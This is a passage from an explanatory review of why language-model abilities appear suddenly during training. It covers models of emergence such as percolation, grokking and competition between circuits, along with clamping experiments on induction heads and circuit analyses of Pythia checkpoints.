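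*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the argument to models limited by both their size and the amount of distinct text. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts well how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. A power law can also arise without discrete skills. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how loss falls with the amount of data from two measurable properties of text: how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The formula has no adjustable constants, and its predictions matched models trained on two collections of text.

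### Scattered facts that link up

Percolation theory studies when randomly placed links join scattered points into one large cluster. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2025) applies it to what a network can infer from its training data. The paper uses a bipartite graph, in which links run only between two sets of points. Here the sets are entities, such as "woman" and "student", and properties, such as "eats" and "jumps". A link means that the training text has mentioned the pair. If the text says that women eat, students eat and students jump, a path runs from "woman" to "jumps", although no sentence has put the two together.

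The threshold follows from counting how far such paths spread. Let there be *E* entities and *K* properties, and let *p* be the share of possible links that are present. An entity has about *pK* links, and each of the properties it reaches has about *pE*, so going across and back multiplies the number of entities reached by *p*²*EK*. Paths die out if this number is below 1 and spread through the graph if it is above 1. The threshold is therefore

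*p* = 1/√(*EK*),

or about √(*EK*) links in total. With 100 entities and 400 properties, 200 of the 40,000 possible links are enough. With 1,600 properties it takes 400, so quadrupling the properties only doubles the number of links required. Just past the threshold, the largest cluster grows from almost nothing in proportion to the excess over the threshold. The curve bends upwards at that point but does not leap.

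Lubana and colleagues tested this on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties divided into ten classes. Every entity in a class could take every property of that class, but the training sentences paired each entity with only 15% of them. A small transformer learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, its success rate at matching verbs with subjects and objects jumped from almost zero to 100%. Near step 10,000, it began to improve at matching entities with descriptive properties, eventually reaching 30–35%. The researchers estimated that a network that only memorized pairs would have started this last stage at about 15% and reached at most 20%, so the transformer was inferring pairs it had never seen.

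Lubana and colleagues then varied the number of properties, *K*, from 14,800 to 38,800. Percolation predicts that the last transition should come later in proportion to √*K*, or 1.6 times later at the top of that range than at the bottom. The measured transitions followed this rule. The transition for a related ability, unscrambling the words of a descriptive sentence, followed *K*^1.5 instead, a factor of 4.2 over the same range. They have no explanation for that exponent.

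The test confirms how the threshold moves but not its location. In the basic set-up, the formula puts the threshold at about 4,000 linked pairs. The network received about 32 descriptive sentences per step, so it had seen that many pairs within roughly 130 steps, but the transition came near step 10,000. The network may need many repetitions to retain a pair, or far more links than the theory requires. The theory also matches the network exactly only if the network can follow paths of any length, and this one had two layers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) repeats a more general caution from earlier theorists that "phase transition" is a metaphor when applied to training, because training happens far from the equilibrium that the physical theory describes.

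### A general method displaces memorised answers

A network may already do well on its training examples by memorising them, so a general method has to displace an existing solution. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) developed a theory of this competition for networks that memorise additions long before they can answer new ones. Their theory relies on weight decay, a common training rule that penalises large weights. More confident answers lower the network's loss but require larger weights, which raise the penalty. A circuit that gives equally confident answers with smaller weights is more efficient, so training eventually favours it.

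Memorising takes more weight with each new example, whereas a general method handles new examples with no extra weight. Suppose that memorising needs one unit of weight per 100 examples and that the general method always needs 20. With 1,000 examples, memorising needs only 10 units, so the network memorises, but with 3,000 it needs 30, so the network ends up using the general method. The two methods need the same weight at 2,000 examples, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. The general method takes over late in training, rather than being used from the start, only if it is also slower to learn.

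They checked this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorised. Each table's strength was the product of two numbers, and training changed each number in proportion to the other, so a table whose numbers started near zero grew slowly. The assembly hypothesis relies on the same kind of mutual dependence between parts. When the general table was efficient but learned slowly, the network memorised first and generalised later. It never generalised when the general table was inefficient, and it generalised without delay when both tables learned equally fast.

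Varma and colleagues tested the theory's predictions on a network that had mastered addition modulo 113 by continuing to train it on a subset of the examples. As the theory predicted, accuracy on unseen additions fell almost to zero when the subset was small enough, and the drop came at the same subset size regardless of the strength of the weight penalty. The theory also allowed, but did not require, the two circuits to coexist near the critical size and give middling accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly ended this way.

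An explanation gains more support from correctly predicting surprising behaviour than from fitting a known curve well. But other researchers have seen delayed generalisation without weight decay, so Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They also say it assumes that no circuits fall between the memorising and generalising circuits in efficiency, which may not be true of ordinary language.

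*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to model size. Larger networks could memorise more examples, but needed fewer to learn the general method instead of memorising. A one-layer transformer of width 64 learned addition modulo 113 from 3,000 examples, while one of width 32 needed 4,000. As a result, an ability can disappear and return as models grow. With 2,600 examples, the smallest networks generalised a little because they could not memorise everything. Networks with widths of 24 to 40 memorised all the examples and failed on new additions, and still larger ones began to generalise again.

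Huang and colleagues also produced a jump in ability as model size increased. When they mixed the additions with subtractions that had random answers, which a network can only memorise, the model had to be about 1,570 times larger before it could do new additions. They suggest that language models learn a similar mixture of facts and rules, and that a network needs enough capacity for the memorised answers before it can use the rest for the general method. Yet doubling the number of random subtractions hardly changed the size at which the ability appeared, which fits poorly with a simple shortage of capacity. They reported only the best of three runs at each size, so their curve does not show how often a network of that size succeeds.

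Besides efficiency, the training data can affect which of the competing circuits a network learns. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds that a network generalises instead of memorising when the diversity of its training data exceeds a critical level, and attributes the switch to how quickly the competing circuits form. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) studies networks that decide whether two points in a graph are connected. A network with *L* layers can solve this properly if no two connected points are more than 3^*L* steps apart, which is nine steps for two layers. The network learns the proper method when most training examples stay within that limit, and a shortcut otherwise.

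### Assembly and scoring can give the same curve

The first model has the same formula as exact-match scoring, with skills in place of digits. For example, one network might need three skills to produce any correct output, while another writes three-digit answers one digit at a time. If each skill or digit is right 20%, then 50%, then 90% of the time, both networks score 0.8%, then 12.5%, then 72.9%. These scores can't be used to distinguish the network that combines skills from the one that gets credit only when its whole answer is correct.

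Partial credit smooths the second network's curve, but the first network's curve still bends because a single missing skill spoils the whole output. However, skills can also affect separate parts of an output, as shape, colour and size did in the image experiment. There, partial credit smoothed the curve even though the network had learned some properties later than others. A curve that becomes smooth under partial credit therefore doesn't rule out assembly, and one that stays sharp could also come from a single indivisible skill or from competition between circuits.

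### What the models predict

The table lists what each model implies. Some entries, especially those on seeds, follow from a model's assumptions, but its creators did not state them explicitly.

| Model | Continuous score on the task | Runs that differ only in seed | Inside the network before the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying skills | Steep for the whole task, often gradual for each skill | Two groups if skills are all-or-nothing, one if they are graded | Most of the skills |
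| Quantization | One drop if the task needs one skill, several small ones if it needs many | Similar, because all learn skills in the same order | No partial version of a missing skill |
| Percolation | Flat, then a bend and steady growth | Similar, because the data set the threshold | Many separate facts |
| Competition | Late improvement on new examples, after good results on training examples | Different near the critical amount of data, similar elsewhere | A memorising circuit, with the general one weak or absent |

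None of the models needs a strict score to produce a sudden change. Lubana and colleagues saw the loss itself drop when their network acquired new abilities. They object that Schaeffer and colleagues' account assumes a power law for the loss on individual tokens, when the evidence for power laws concerns averages. The distinction matters because in the quantization model the average loss follows a power law but the loss on individual tokens does not. Lubana and colleagues also question token edit distance as a measure of progress in arithmetic. For 10+11, the answers 22 and 11 get the same mark because each has one wrong digit, though 22 is much closer to 21.

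In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, networks of the same size, trained on the same task with different random seeds, split into a group that could add long numbers and a group that could not. Neither a model with a fixed order of learning nor one with a threshold set by the data alone would produce that split. Michaud and colleagues noticed something similar in their parity task, where the results varied irregularly with network size, possibly because the starting weights influenced which skills a network learned.

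The other two models both allow such a split but make different predictions about the networks that fail. In one, if an ability needs ten all-or-nothing skills, then when half the runs have all ten, the other half have 8.7 on average. The competition model predicts that a failed network contains a memorising circuit that does well on its training examples. Looking inside the failed networks could distinguish these cases.

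There is some evidence about what exists before a jump. In the repetition task of Baherwani and colleagues, two attention heads spread their attention almost evenly at the last checkpoint before the jump. By the next checkpoint, they had the previous-token and copying patterns that the task requires. It looks more like the two parts formed together than like they were already complete and only became connected at the jump, though one could have formed shortly before the other between those checkpoints.

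The models are compatible. A skill that the quantization model treats as indivisible might itself be a circuit that needed several parts, and Michaud and colleagues say that a hierarchy of dependent skills might be more realistic than their independent ones. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) builds such a hierarchy. A network acquires an advanced skill only once it has all the prerequisites and at least one relevant concept, and two skills become linked when the training text connects them in enough different ways. The paper's model combines the all-or-nothing rule of the first model with the graph of the third.

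### What counts as one skill

All of these models require a choice about what counts as a part, and a success rate alone cannot determine that choice. A rate of 25% fits one skill that works 25% of the time or two that each work independently 50% of the time. Adding two-digit numbers could count as one skill, as three (the ones digit, the carry and the tens digit), or as a hundred remembered sums of digit pairs. Each choice gives a different *n*, and so a different prediction of how sharply the ability should appear.

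Okawa and colleagues chose shape, colour and size as the parts, but another of their experiments shows that a network can divide things up differently. When the label for "small" occurred in training only with triangles, the model drew small triangles even when asked for small circles. It had learned "small triangle" as a unit. Further training on the missing combinations did not correct this.

In the quantization experiments on Pythia, the researchers tried sorting the tokens into many different numbers of groups because the theory does not determine the right number. Arora and Goyal avoid this problem by never listing the skills, but as a result their theory cannot predict when any particular ability will appear. In the percolation experiment, the classes of entities and properties were part of the artificial language, and nobody has a comparable graph for English.

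The competition theory was easier to test on modular addition because other researchers had already worked out the general circuit. Varma and colleagues could use this knowledge to select networks that relied almost entirely on that circuit. Huang and colleagues treated accuracy on unseen examples as the sign of a general circuit, which is simpler but assumes part of what the theory is meant to explain.

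In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) accept such assumptions about what networks learn as an interim step, but want theory eventually to derive them from the training process. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text that compares several of these models, recommends confirming a model's hidden variables by intervening on the network. For addition, that would mean finding a mechanism for the carry and showing that the network depends on it before counting the carry as a skill.

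## Experiments that supply or withhold a part during training

If an ability appears only after parts that depend on each other have formed, a network that has one of those parts from the start should acquire the ability sooner. Removing parts from a trained network, as Dong did, cannot test this prediction. Researchers have tested it on small transformers, mostly with tasks whose solutions they already knew.

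### How an induction head continues a sequence

Many of these experiments concern the induction head. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the sequence A B C A B, which should continue with C because C followed B the first time. A transformer can do this with two attention heads in different layers:

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to each position's residual stream a record of the token just before it. The stream at C then contains both "this is C" and "the token before was B".
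2. In the later layer, the induction head works at the final B. It gives most of its attention to the position whose record matches, which is C.
3. The induction head copies C into the stream at the final B, which raises the probability of C as the next token.

Neither head is enough alone. Without the previous-token head, the stream at C holds no information about B, so the induction head has nothing to match. If the induction head is missing instead, the record at C never reaches the end of the sequence. Together, the two heads can continue a repeating string even when its tokens are random.

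Induction heads form abruptly during training, at about the same time as models become much better at in-context learning (using information or examples given in the prompt). This timing suggests, but doesn't establish, that induction heads cause the improvement.

### Clamping pieces of the induction circuit

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer transformers, with attention heads but no MLPs, on a task that calls for an induction head. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then repeated one of the characters, and the network had to output its label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so memorising them didn't help. The network soon learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy. Accuracy stayed at that level for a long time, then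 rose quickly to 99.99%.

To find out what was delaying the network's learning, the researchers used a method they call clamping. At every training step, they overwrote the result of a chosen operation with the correct values while the rest of the network learned as usual. For example, they could force a first-layer head to always attend to the previous token. They applied different clamps to a network with one active second-layer head.

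| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Only where the previous-token head attends | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | A short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
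| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |
| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smoothly from the start |

The loss still dropped suddenly as long as the network had two or more pieces to learn, though supplying one piece made the drop quicker. The drop became smooth, or nearly smooth, only when a single piece was left to learn. Singh and colleagues conclude that the previous-token step, matching and copying interact to produce the sudden drop. Earlier researchers had focused on matching and often assumed that copying was easy.

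A small calculation shows why the pieces hold each other back. Singh and colleagues use a model with three vectors, but single numbers will do. Suppose the network's output is the product *abc*, each number should be 1, and the loss is ½(1 − *abc*)². Training then changes *a* at the rate

*bc*(1 − *abc*).

If all three numbers start at 0.1, that rate is about 0.01. The rate is about 0.1 if *c* starts at 1 instead, and 0.9 if *b* and *c* both do. In the last case the rate is 1 − *a*, which is highest at the start, so there is no plateau.

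This differs from the multiplying skills of Okawa and colleagues, where only the score is a product and the network learns each skill at a pace that doesn't depend on the others. Singh and colleagues have evidence that the pace of learning one piece of a circuit does depend on the other pieces. They took successive checkpoints from an ordinary run and gave each one a perfect attention pattern, so that the loss depended on how well the network could copy. Copying also appeared in a jump by this measure. But when they clamped matching from the beginning of training, the network learned to copy smoothly and much sooner. The jump in the ordinary run therefore came from copying's dependence on the other pieces, though anyone who studies only saved checkpoints could easily take it for a property of copying itself.

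How long each piece takes to learn also depends on a different feature of the data. When the researchers increased the number of characters, matching took longer to learn but copying did not, and when they increased the number of labels, copying took longer but matching did not. Either change delayed the jump in the full network, so a late jump isn't enough to tell which piece was slow.

These pieces are operations that are not tied to particular heads. The full network had eight heads in its second layer, and many of them became induction heads. Removing the strongest one after training lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other had almost no effect. A network with only one active head in that layer still learned the task, but later.

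The experiments provide less evidence about how finished parts become connected. Singh and colleagues first tried to supply the previous-token step by inserting first-layer weights from a trained network. Learning was much faster if that network had started from the same seed. With weights from another seed, the second layer had to learn to read from directions in the residual stream that did not suit its starting weights. They avoided this problem by clamping activations instead, but the clamp kept the first layer's output separate from the original tokens, which made the connection easier to learn than it normally is.

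Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, took the opposite approach and withheld everything except the circuit. They simplified a two-layer transformer until they could prove that training from zero weights would change only 19 independent quantities, however large the network. The three that became large closely match the three pieces that Singh and colleagues found. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the final item attend to the matching label, and one passes that label to the output. When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, the jump came slightly earlier than it did without this restriction, so the three parts are enough to explain the plateau in this simplified network. They also prove that the three always emerge in the same order, which researchers could miss if their checkpoints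 are widely spaced.

### Biasing attention towards the right positions

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that supplying some parts helps far more than supplying others. In their main task, a network reads 16 numbers, repeats the first, then gives the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. For example, the correct output for an input beginning 5, 9, 14 begins 5, 14, 6. A transformer with one layer and one attention head can do this perfectly if, for each sum, the head attends to the two numbers being added.

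The loss stayed on a plateau and then fell suddenly, but the share of the head's attention on the right positions rose gradually and was already growing during the plateau. In that period, the network gave the first number correctly, which it only had to copy, but otherwise tended to repeat one token. Gopalani and Hu saw a similar partial solution when they trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits. That network first learned the leading digit of the answer, a 0 or 1 that depends on whether there is a carry out of the thousands column.

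They then multiplied the attention at the right positions by a constant during training. A factor of 10 shortened the plateau, and factors of 0.5 and 0.2 lengthened it. This is good evidence that attention controls the timing, because a disturbance that merely ended the plateau early would not explain why weaker attention delayed the jump. Baherwani and colleagues added a similar bias in a task of their own, and their network learned smoothly and almost at once.

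Gopalani and Hu fixed some components at their final values from an earlier run and retrained the others from random weights. Fixing attention and the embeddings it works on removed the plateau. Fixing the MLP, or the embeddings alone, left a long plateau. The slow part was therefore learning where to attend, and having the other components already trained did little to speed this up.

The softmax, the usual formula for turning attention scores into weights that sum to one, is one known cause of slow learning because it can make the training signal very small. Gopalani and Hu left it out of their main experiments and still found plateaus, though adding it back made the plateaus longer. They do not explain why attention is slow to learn in these tasks.

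### Why sparse attention starts slowly

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *The emergence of sparse attention*. Attention is sparse when nearly all of it goes to a few positions, as it does in both heads of an induction circuit. In their toy task, the input is *T* random vectors of *d* numbers each, and the correct output is the last vector multiplied by a fixed matrix. The model averages all the vectors, weighted by its attention, and multiplies the result by a learned matrix. It has to learn both the fixed matrix and to attend to the last vector.

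At first the model attends equally to every vector. With 500 vectors, the one that matters makes up 0.2% of the average and the rest is noise, so the matrix improves very slowly. The attention doesn't change at first, because the matrix starts at zero and the output is the same wherever the model attends. Once the matrix has improved a little, attending more to the last vector lowers the loss slightly. Learning then accelerates, because the extra attention gives the matrix a clearer signal and a better matrix makes the attention more useful.

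Let *w* measure how far the matrix has moved towards the right one, and let *s* be the lead of the last vector's attention score over the others. Near the start of training, their rates of change are approximately

rate of *w* = λ(1 + *s*) and rate of *s* = λ*w*, where λ = 1/(*T*√*d*).

The solution is *w* = sinh(λ*t*) and *s* = cosh(λ*t*) − 1, where *t* is training time. When λ*t* is 0.1, *w* is about 0.1 and *s* is 0.005, so the matrix moves first. The two then grow together, nearly exponentially. The wait is roughly proportional to 1/λ = *T*√*d*, apart from a slowly growing factor.

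The toy model's full equations also suggest why a finished MLP did not remove Gopalani and Hu's plateau. If the toy model started with a finished matrix, it would still give the last vector only 1/*T* of its attention. Attention grows slowly while it is small, so a shorter plateau would remain. If the model started with finished attention instead, the matrix would improve quickly from the first step. Zucchet and colleagues designed the model for a different task, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

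They measured how long the plateau lasted in the toy model and in ordinary transformers, and fitted power laws to the lengths. One of the transformer tasks was associative recall, in which the network reads pairs of tokens and then has to complete one of the pairs, usually with an induction head. The table gives the factor by which the plateau lengthens under the fitted laws.

| Experiment | Input twice as long | Vectors or vocabulary twice as large |
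|---|---|---|
| Toy model | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Transformer on a more realistic version of the toy task | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Transformer on associative recall | 4.8 | 1.7 |

The laws fitted the measurements closely, but the exponents differ so much between tasks that anyone with a new task would have to measure them again. The exponents also depended on the optimiser, the procedure that turns the training signal into weight changes. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that input length matters most in associative recall because the network must learn two sparse patterns jointly. Consistent with this, the two attention layers learned their patterns simultaneously, in a single jump. Muşat and colleagues support this explanation with a proof that the time until their induction head forms grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length would quadruple the time. In *Predicting the Emergence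 of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) could use batch size and context length to predict when induction heads form in real language models, regardless of model size.

### Repetition brings the jump forward

The theory predicts that repetition shortens the wait, and it distinguishes two kinds of repetition. If the relevant vector appears *B* times in the same input, it gets *B* times as much attention at the start, so the wait should shrink by a factor of *B*. The wait shrank by this factor in the toy model.

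The other kind is repetition across training examples. Suppose that a particular vector is the relevant one in a share *p* of all inputs. The model learns to handle that vector early, which teaches it where to attend, and the better attention then helps with every other vector. The theory divides the wait by

√(*p*²*d* + (1 − *p*)²).

With vectors of 64 numbers and *p* = 0.3, the speed-up factor is 2.5, so the jump comes after 40% of the usual time. The speed-up also appeared on test inputs without the repeated vector. In associative recall, the ability appeared up to four times sooner with repetition within an input and up to two times sooner with repetition across inputs.

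Repeating tokens within training inputs can help a general circuit form, but too much repetition can also reinforce a shortcut that competes with it. If the tested token often appears several times in an input, the network can predict the most frequent partner instead of finding the right pair. This shortcut lowers the training loss but fails on inputs without repetition. With heavy repetition in training, accuracy on such inputs sometimes began to rise only late.

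For induction heads, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) gives evidence against the idea that repetition works because certain examples set off the jump. The training examples that most helped the heads form were spread evenly over training rather than concentrated around the jump. Examples from earlier or later stages worked as replacements during the jump, and hiding 95% of the examples in that period did not stop the mechanism from developing.

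### Patterns learned one after another

The parts of an induction circuit are almost useless alone, and training looks different when each part lowers the loss by itself. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, studied such a case with sequences from a Markov chain, a random process in which a fixed number of earlier tokens determine the probabilities for the next one. In their chain, the next token depended on the last 12, in three groups of four, with the most recent group having the strongest influence and the oldest the weakest.

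A transformer with one layer and three heads learned the groups in order of influence. All three heads started with their attention spread evenly. By step 60, all of them attended mainly to the most recent group. By step 300, one head had moved to the middle group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group. The heads could have split up the groups from the start, but each head improved most by learning the strongest pattern first.

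For comparison, Yüksel and colleagues trained other transformers that had access to only the last four or the last eight tokens. The full network's predictions first approached those of the four-token network and then those of the eight-token network, so at each stage it learned both where to attend and what to do with the information. A test of only the oldest four tokens' influence would show one late jump but not the two stages before it.

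This order resembles the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, in which networks learn the most useful skills first. Yüksel and colleagues tested it by changing how useful each pattern was. Bigger differences in usefulness separated the stages more clearly. When the patterns were equally useful, chance differences between the heads determined which one the network learned first, and it then learned the other two together.

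They also removed those chance differences by giving all the heads identical starting weights. The network learned the first pattern and never progressed, even though it had enough heads for the whole task, because identical heads receive identical updates and so stay identical. Smaller initial differences also slowed learning, which is one way a random seed can affect when an ability appears.

With fewer training sequences, the network also completed fewer stages. When it had only 600, it attended to the first two groups and almost ignored the third. A mathematical analysis of a simplified version explains the order. It shows that nearly identical heads stay together for a time, and that when one moves to a new pattern, the others adjust to cancel the errors it makes on the way. The proofs assume that the patterns do not overlap and have clearly different strengths.

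### From small networks to language models

There is strong evidence that dependence between parts causes the plateau and the jump in these small networks, because the jump moved or vanished when researchers changed the parts. The researchers had to know the correct solution to make these changes. They can't clamp a language model's attention to the right pattern in the same way, because ordinary text has no single right pattern.

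There are also reasons to expect other causes in large models. Zucchet and colleagues point out that networks without attention can learn abruptly too. They add that most reported jumps in large models appear when performance is plotted against total computation, which combines model size with training length, so either could be the cause.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, withheld a part without knowing the full solution. They trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on ordinary text but ignored its loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, about 32% of the total. The model could still read those tokens but was not directly trained to copy. After 5,000 steps, it continued random repeated sequences correctly 13% of the time, compared with 94% for a normally trained model. Ignoring the loss on the same number of randomly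 chosen tokens also gave 94%, so the general reduction in training signal did not cause the drop.

Induction heads no longer formed suddenly in the altered model. In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads became very good at attending to the match, but in the altered one only one did, and it developed gradually. The altered model still learned in-context tasks whose answers it could not copy, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". It averaged 19.5% over 34 such tasks, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. When the researchers kept the answer out of the examples, the altered model did better than the normal one, at 22.1% against 15.1%, and both models began to improve at about the same time.

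The jump in induction heads was therefore not necessary for these tasks, although researchers had taken its timing as a sign that it enabled in-context learning more broadly. Some weak copying survived and could have made a small contribution. The main comparison used only one seed for each kind of training, but two further runs and a larger model with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

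Şahin and colleagues also supplied a part to an untrained network. They took an early layer's output from the normal model at step 5,000, when it already contained information about previous tokens, and inserted it into the same model with its random starting weights. The highest score of any head for attending to the match, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that scored highest were also among the top five at the end of normal training. A rough version of the later part may therefore exist by chance before training begins, in which case the seed would influence which heads develop it.

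## Following circuits through the checkpoints of language models

Researchers can also study how an ability forms without changing the training. They search the checkpoints of a finished run for where the ability appeared, then compare the network just before and just after that point.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) popularized this approach. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed transformers of many sizes through training and measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The difference grew sharply during a short window early in training, when induction heads also formed. The change was large enough to leave a bump in the overall loss curve.

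Only part of their evidence that the heads caused the improvement came from interventions. In small models, they removed heads one at a time and found that removing induction heads harmed in-context learning the most. They also changed the architecture so that a head could match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models, which cannot normally form induction heads, then went through the same improvement, and deeper models went through it sooner. For large models, their evidence was mainly that the heads and the improvement appeared at the same time, which could also happen if the two developed separately. The model that Şahin and colleagues discouraged from copying is a reason for caution, since it learned many in-context tasks without a burst of induction heads.

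Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found the same timing in Pythia. At most model sizes, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training (around step 1,000).

### Jumps on a single prompt

Baherwani and colleagues gave four tasks to their Pythia models, which had 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each task was a single prompt with one correct next token. The models had to repeat a string of numbers, finish a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, and identify an indirect object. In the indirect object task, the model reads that Mary and John went to a store, followed by "John gave a drink to", and has to supply "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Even at about the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), most runs never learned this task.

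An ability counted as having emerged if the right token was the model's top choice at the final checkpoint. To find when it became the top choice, the researchers tested a checkpoint in the middle of the run, kept the half that had to contain the change, and repeated. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. They estimated the time of emergence as the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it. The search works only if the model keeps getting the answer right after it first does so, which they checked.

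Being the top choice is all-or-nothing, so they also plotted the probability of the correct token. In one training run of a 410-million-parameter model, it stayed near zero for most of training and then rose sharply to about 0.6, according to *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a less technical account of the same work.

Even a plot of probability can hide progress. If the probability of the right token rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100, the loss on that token falls from 10.8 to 4.6, but both probabilities look like zero on the plot. Here, though, the model's progress must also have sped up. If the probability was 1% at the last checkpoint before the jump, rising to 60% lowered the loss by 4.1 within 1,000 steps. At that pace, a model would get from a random guess among 50,000 tokens to 60% in about 2,500 steps, yet this one spent most of a 143,000-step run near zero.

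To see what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues ran the same prompt through the checkpoints before and after the jump. They copied one head's attention pattern from the later checkpoint into the earlier one and measured how much the probability of the right token rose. After testing every head this way, they inserted the patterns of the most helpful heads together, up to 16 of them. Inserting more patterns recovered more of the performance gap between the two checkpoints. In the number-copying task, two heads were enough for most of the gain.

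The patch changes only where a head attends. How the head uses the information it finds there, and everything in the MLPs, still comes from the earlier checkpoint. Those parts must already have been good enough, so learning where to attend was the bottleneck. This fits Gopalani and Hu's finding that fixing the attention, but not the MLP, removed the plateau in small networks.

Many of the heads that ranked highest at early checkpoints were turning into attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of what it is. The researchers discarded any head whose attention to the first token rose at every position, so the 16 heads are the more interpretable part of a larger set. They also found that different prompts for the same task jumped at different times within one run. In seven runs at 410 million parameters, they compared the 16 most helpful heads for different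 copying prompts. On average, the sets shared 23% of their combined members, against about 5% expected by chance, but the figure ranged from 7% in one run to 46% in another. A run can therefore use many of the same heads for two prompts and still learn to answer them at different times. The researchers speculate that the model learns how to copy separately from when to copy.

### Which attention patterns are hard to find

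To study what delays a pattern, Baherwani and colleagues designed two tasks with known solutions. In the linear map task, a network reads 16 random bits and outputs 16 more. Each output bit depends on whether three of the input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The three positions differ between output bits but stay fixed throughout training.

A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned the output bits one at a time, and the loss on each bit stayed flat and then dropped. During one such drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads shifted from attending almost uniformly to attending to the three correct positions. The learning order varied with the seed.

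The task was easy when each output depended on very few or nearly all of the 16 bits, and hardest when it depended on about half. There are 560 ways to choose 3 positions out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose 8. With 32 bits and 16 relevant positions, there are about 600 million. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* concludes that training resembles a search through possible patterns. The network could learn the version that uses all 16 bits, so the arithmetic is not the obstacle. With 8 relevant bits, it made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but when the researchers biased its attention towards the right positions, it learned the task in under 1,000.

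The other task used cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which a rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. A four-layer network saw 16 successive rows and had to work out which of 256 rules applied. The attention pattern is simple, since each cell depends only on the three nearest cells in the row above. Yet as the rows grew from 4 cells to 256, the loss curve went from smooth to abrupt, and with 512 cells no network made progress in 10,000 steps. With the attention bias, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at any row length. Changing the number of rules or colours mostly did not change the plateau. The researchers kept the number of tokens per batch constant, so longer rows also meant fewer examples per batch, which could account for part of the delay.

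They then asked which kind of larger network learns faster. They fixed the total width at 128 and varied how it was divided, from one head working with 128 numbers to 128 heads with one number each. More heads generally helped more than larger heads. Networks with 128 heads of size one learned linear maps quickly but learned the automata slowly, probably because a head needs some capacity to store information about an automaton's rule. The researchers suggest that each head searches for the pattern separately, so more heads give the network more chances to find it. Extra layers helped with the automata but hurt on linear maps, where networks with 8 or 12 layers failed completely.

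If this explanation carries over to language models, it would account for why larger Pythia models acquire abilities earlier and in more of their runs. But the larger models differ in depth and width as well as in number of heads, and nobody varied these separately. The patterns in both synthetic tasks also depend on fixed positions, whereas an induction head has to find its target by content. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that content-based patterns may behave differently.

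Beyond a certain size, larger models may also lose their advantage in learning speed. When Tigges and colleagues tested Pythia models on indirect object identification, those with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned it fastest, while those with 6.9 billion and 12 billion learned it about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model.

### The same algorithm with different heads

Tigges and colleagues mainly studied what happens to a circuit after it forms. They searched for circuits for four tasks at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. A circuit had to reproduce at least 80% of the full model's performance with at most 5% of its connections.

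They described the finished circuit for indirect object identification as three steps. First, some heads detect that a name has occurred before. Next, other heads use this to steer attention away from the repeated name. Finally, name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

The attention heads that performed these functions changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. In another task, the model must give a year later than a stated one. The main head for finding the next item in a series lost that function late in training, just as a different head took it up. Task performance hardly changed in either case.

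The researchers tested whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads by measuring how much of the effect at each step came from the types of head in their description. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. It stayed stable over training and was similarly high in larger models, although the 160-million-parameter model did not use one type of head that the others used to detect repetition.

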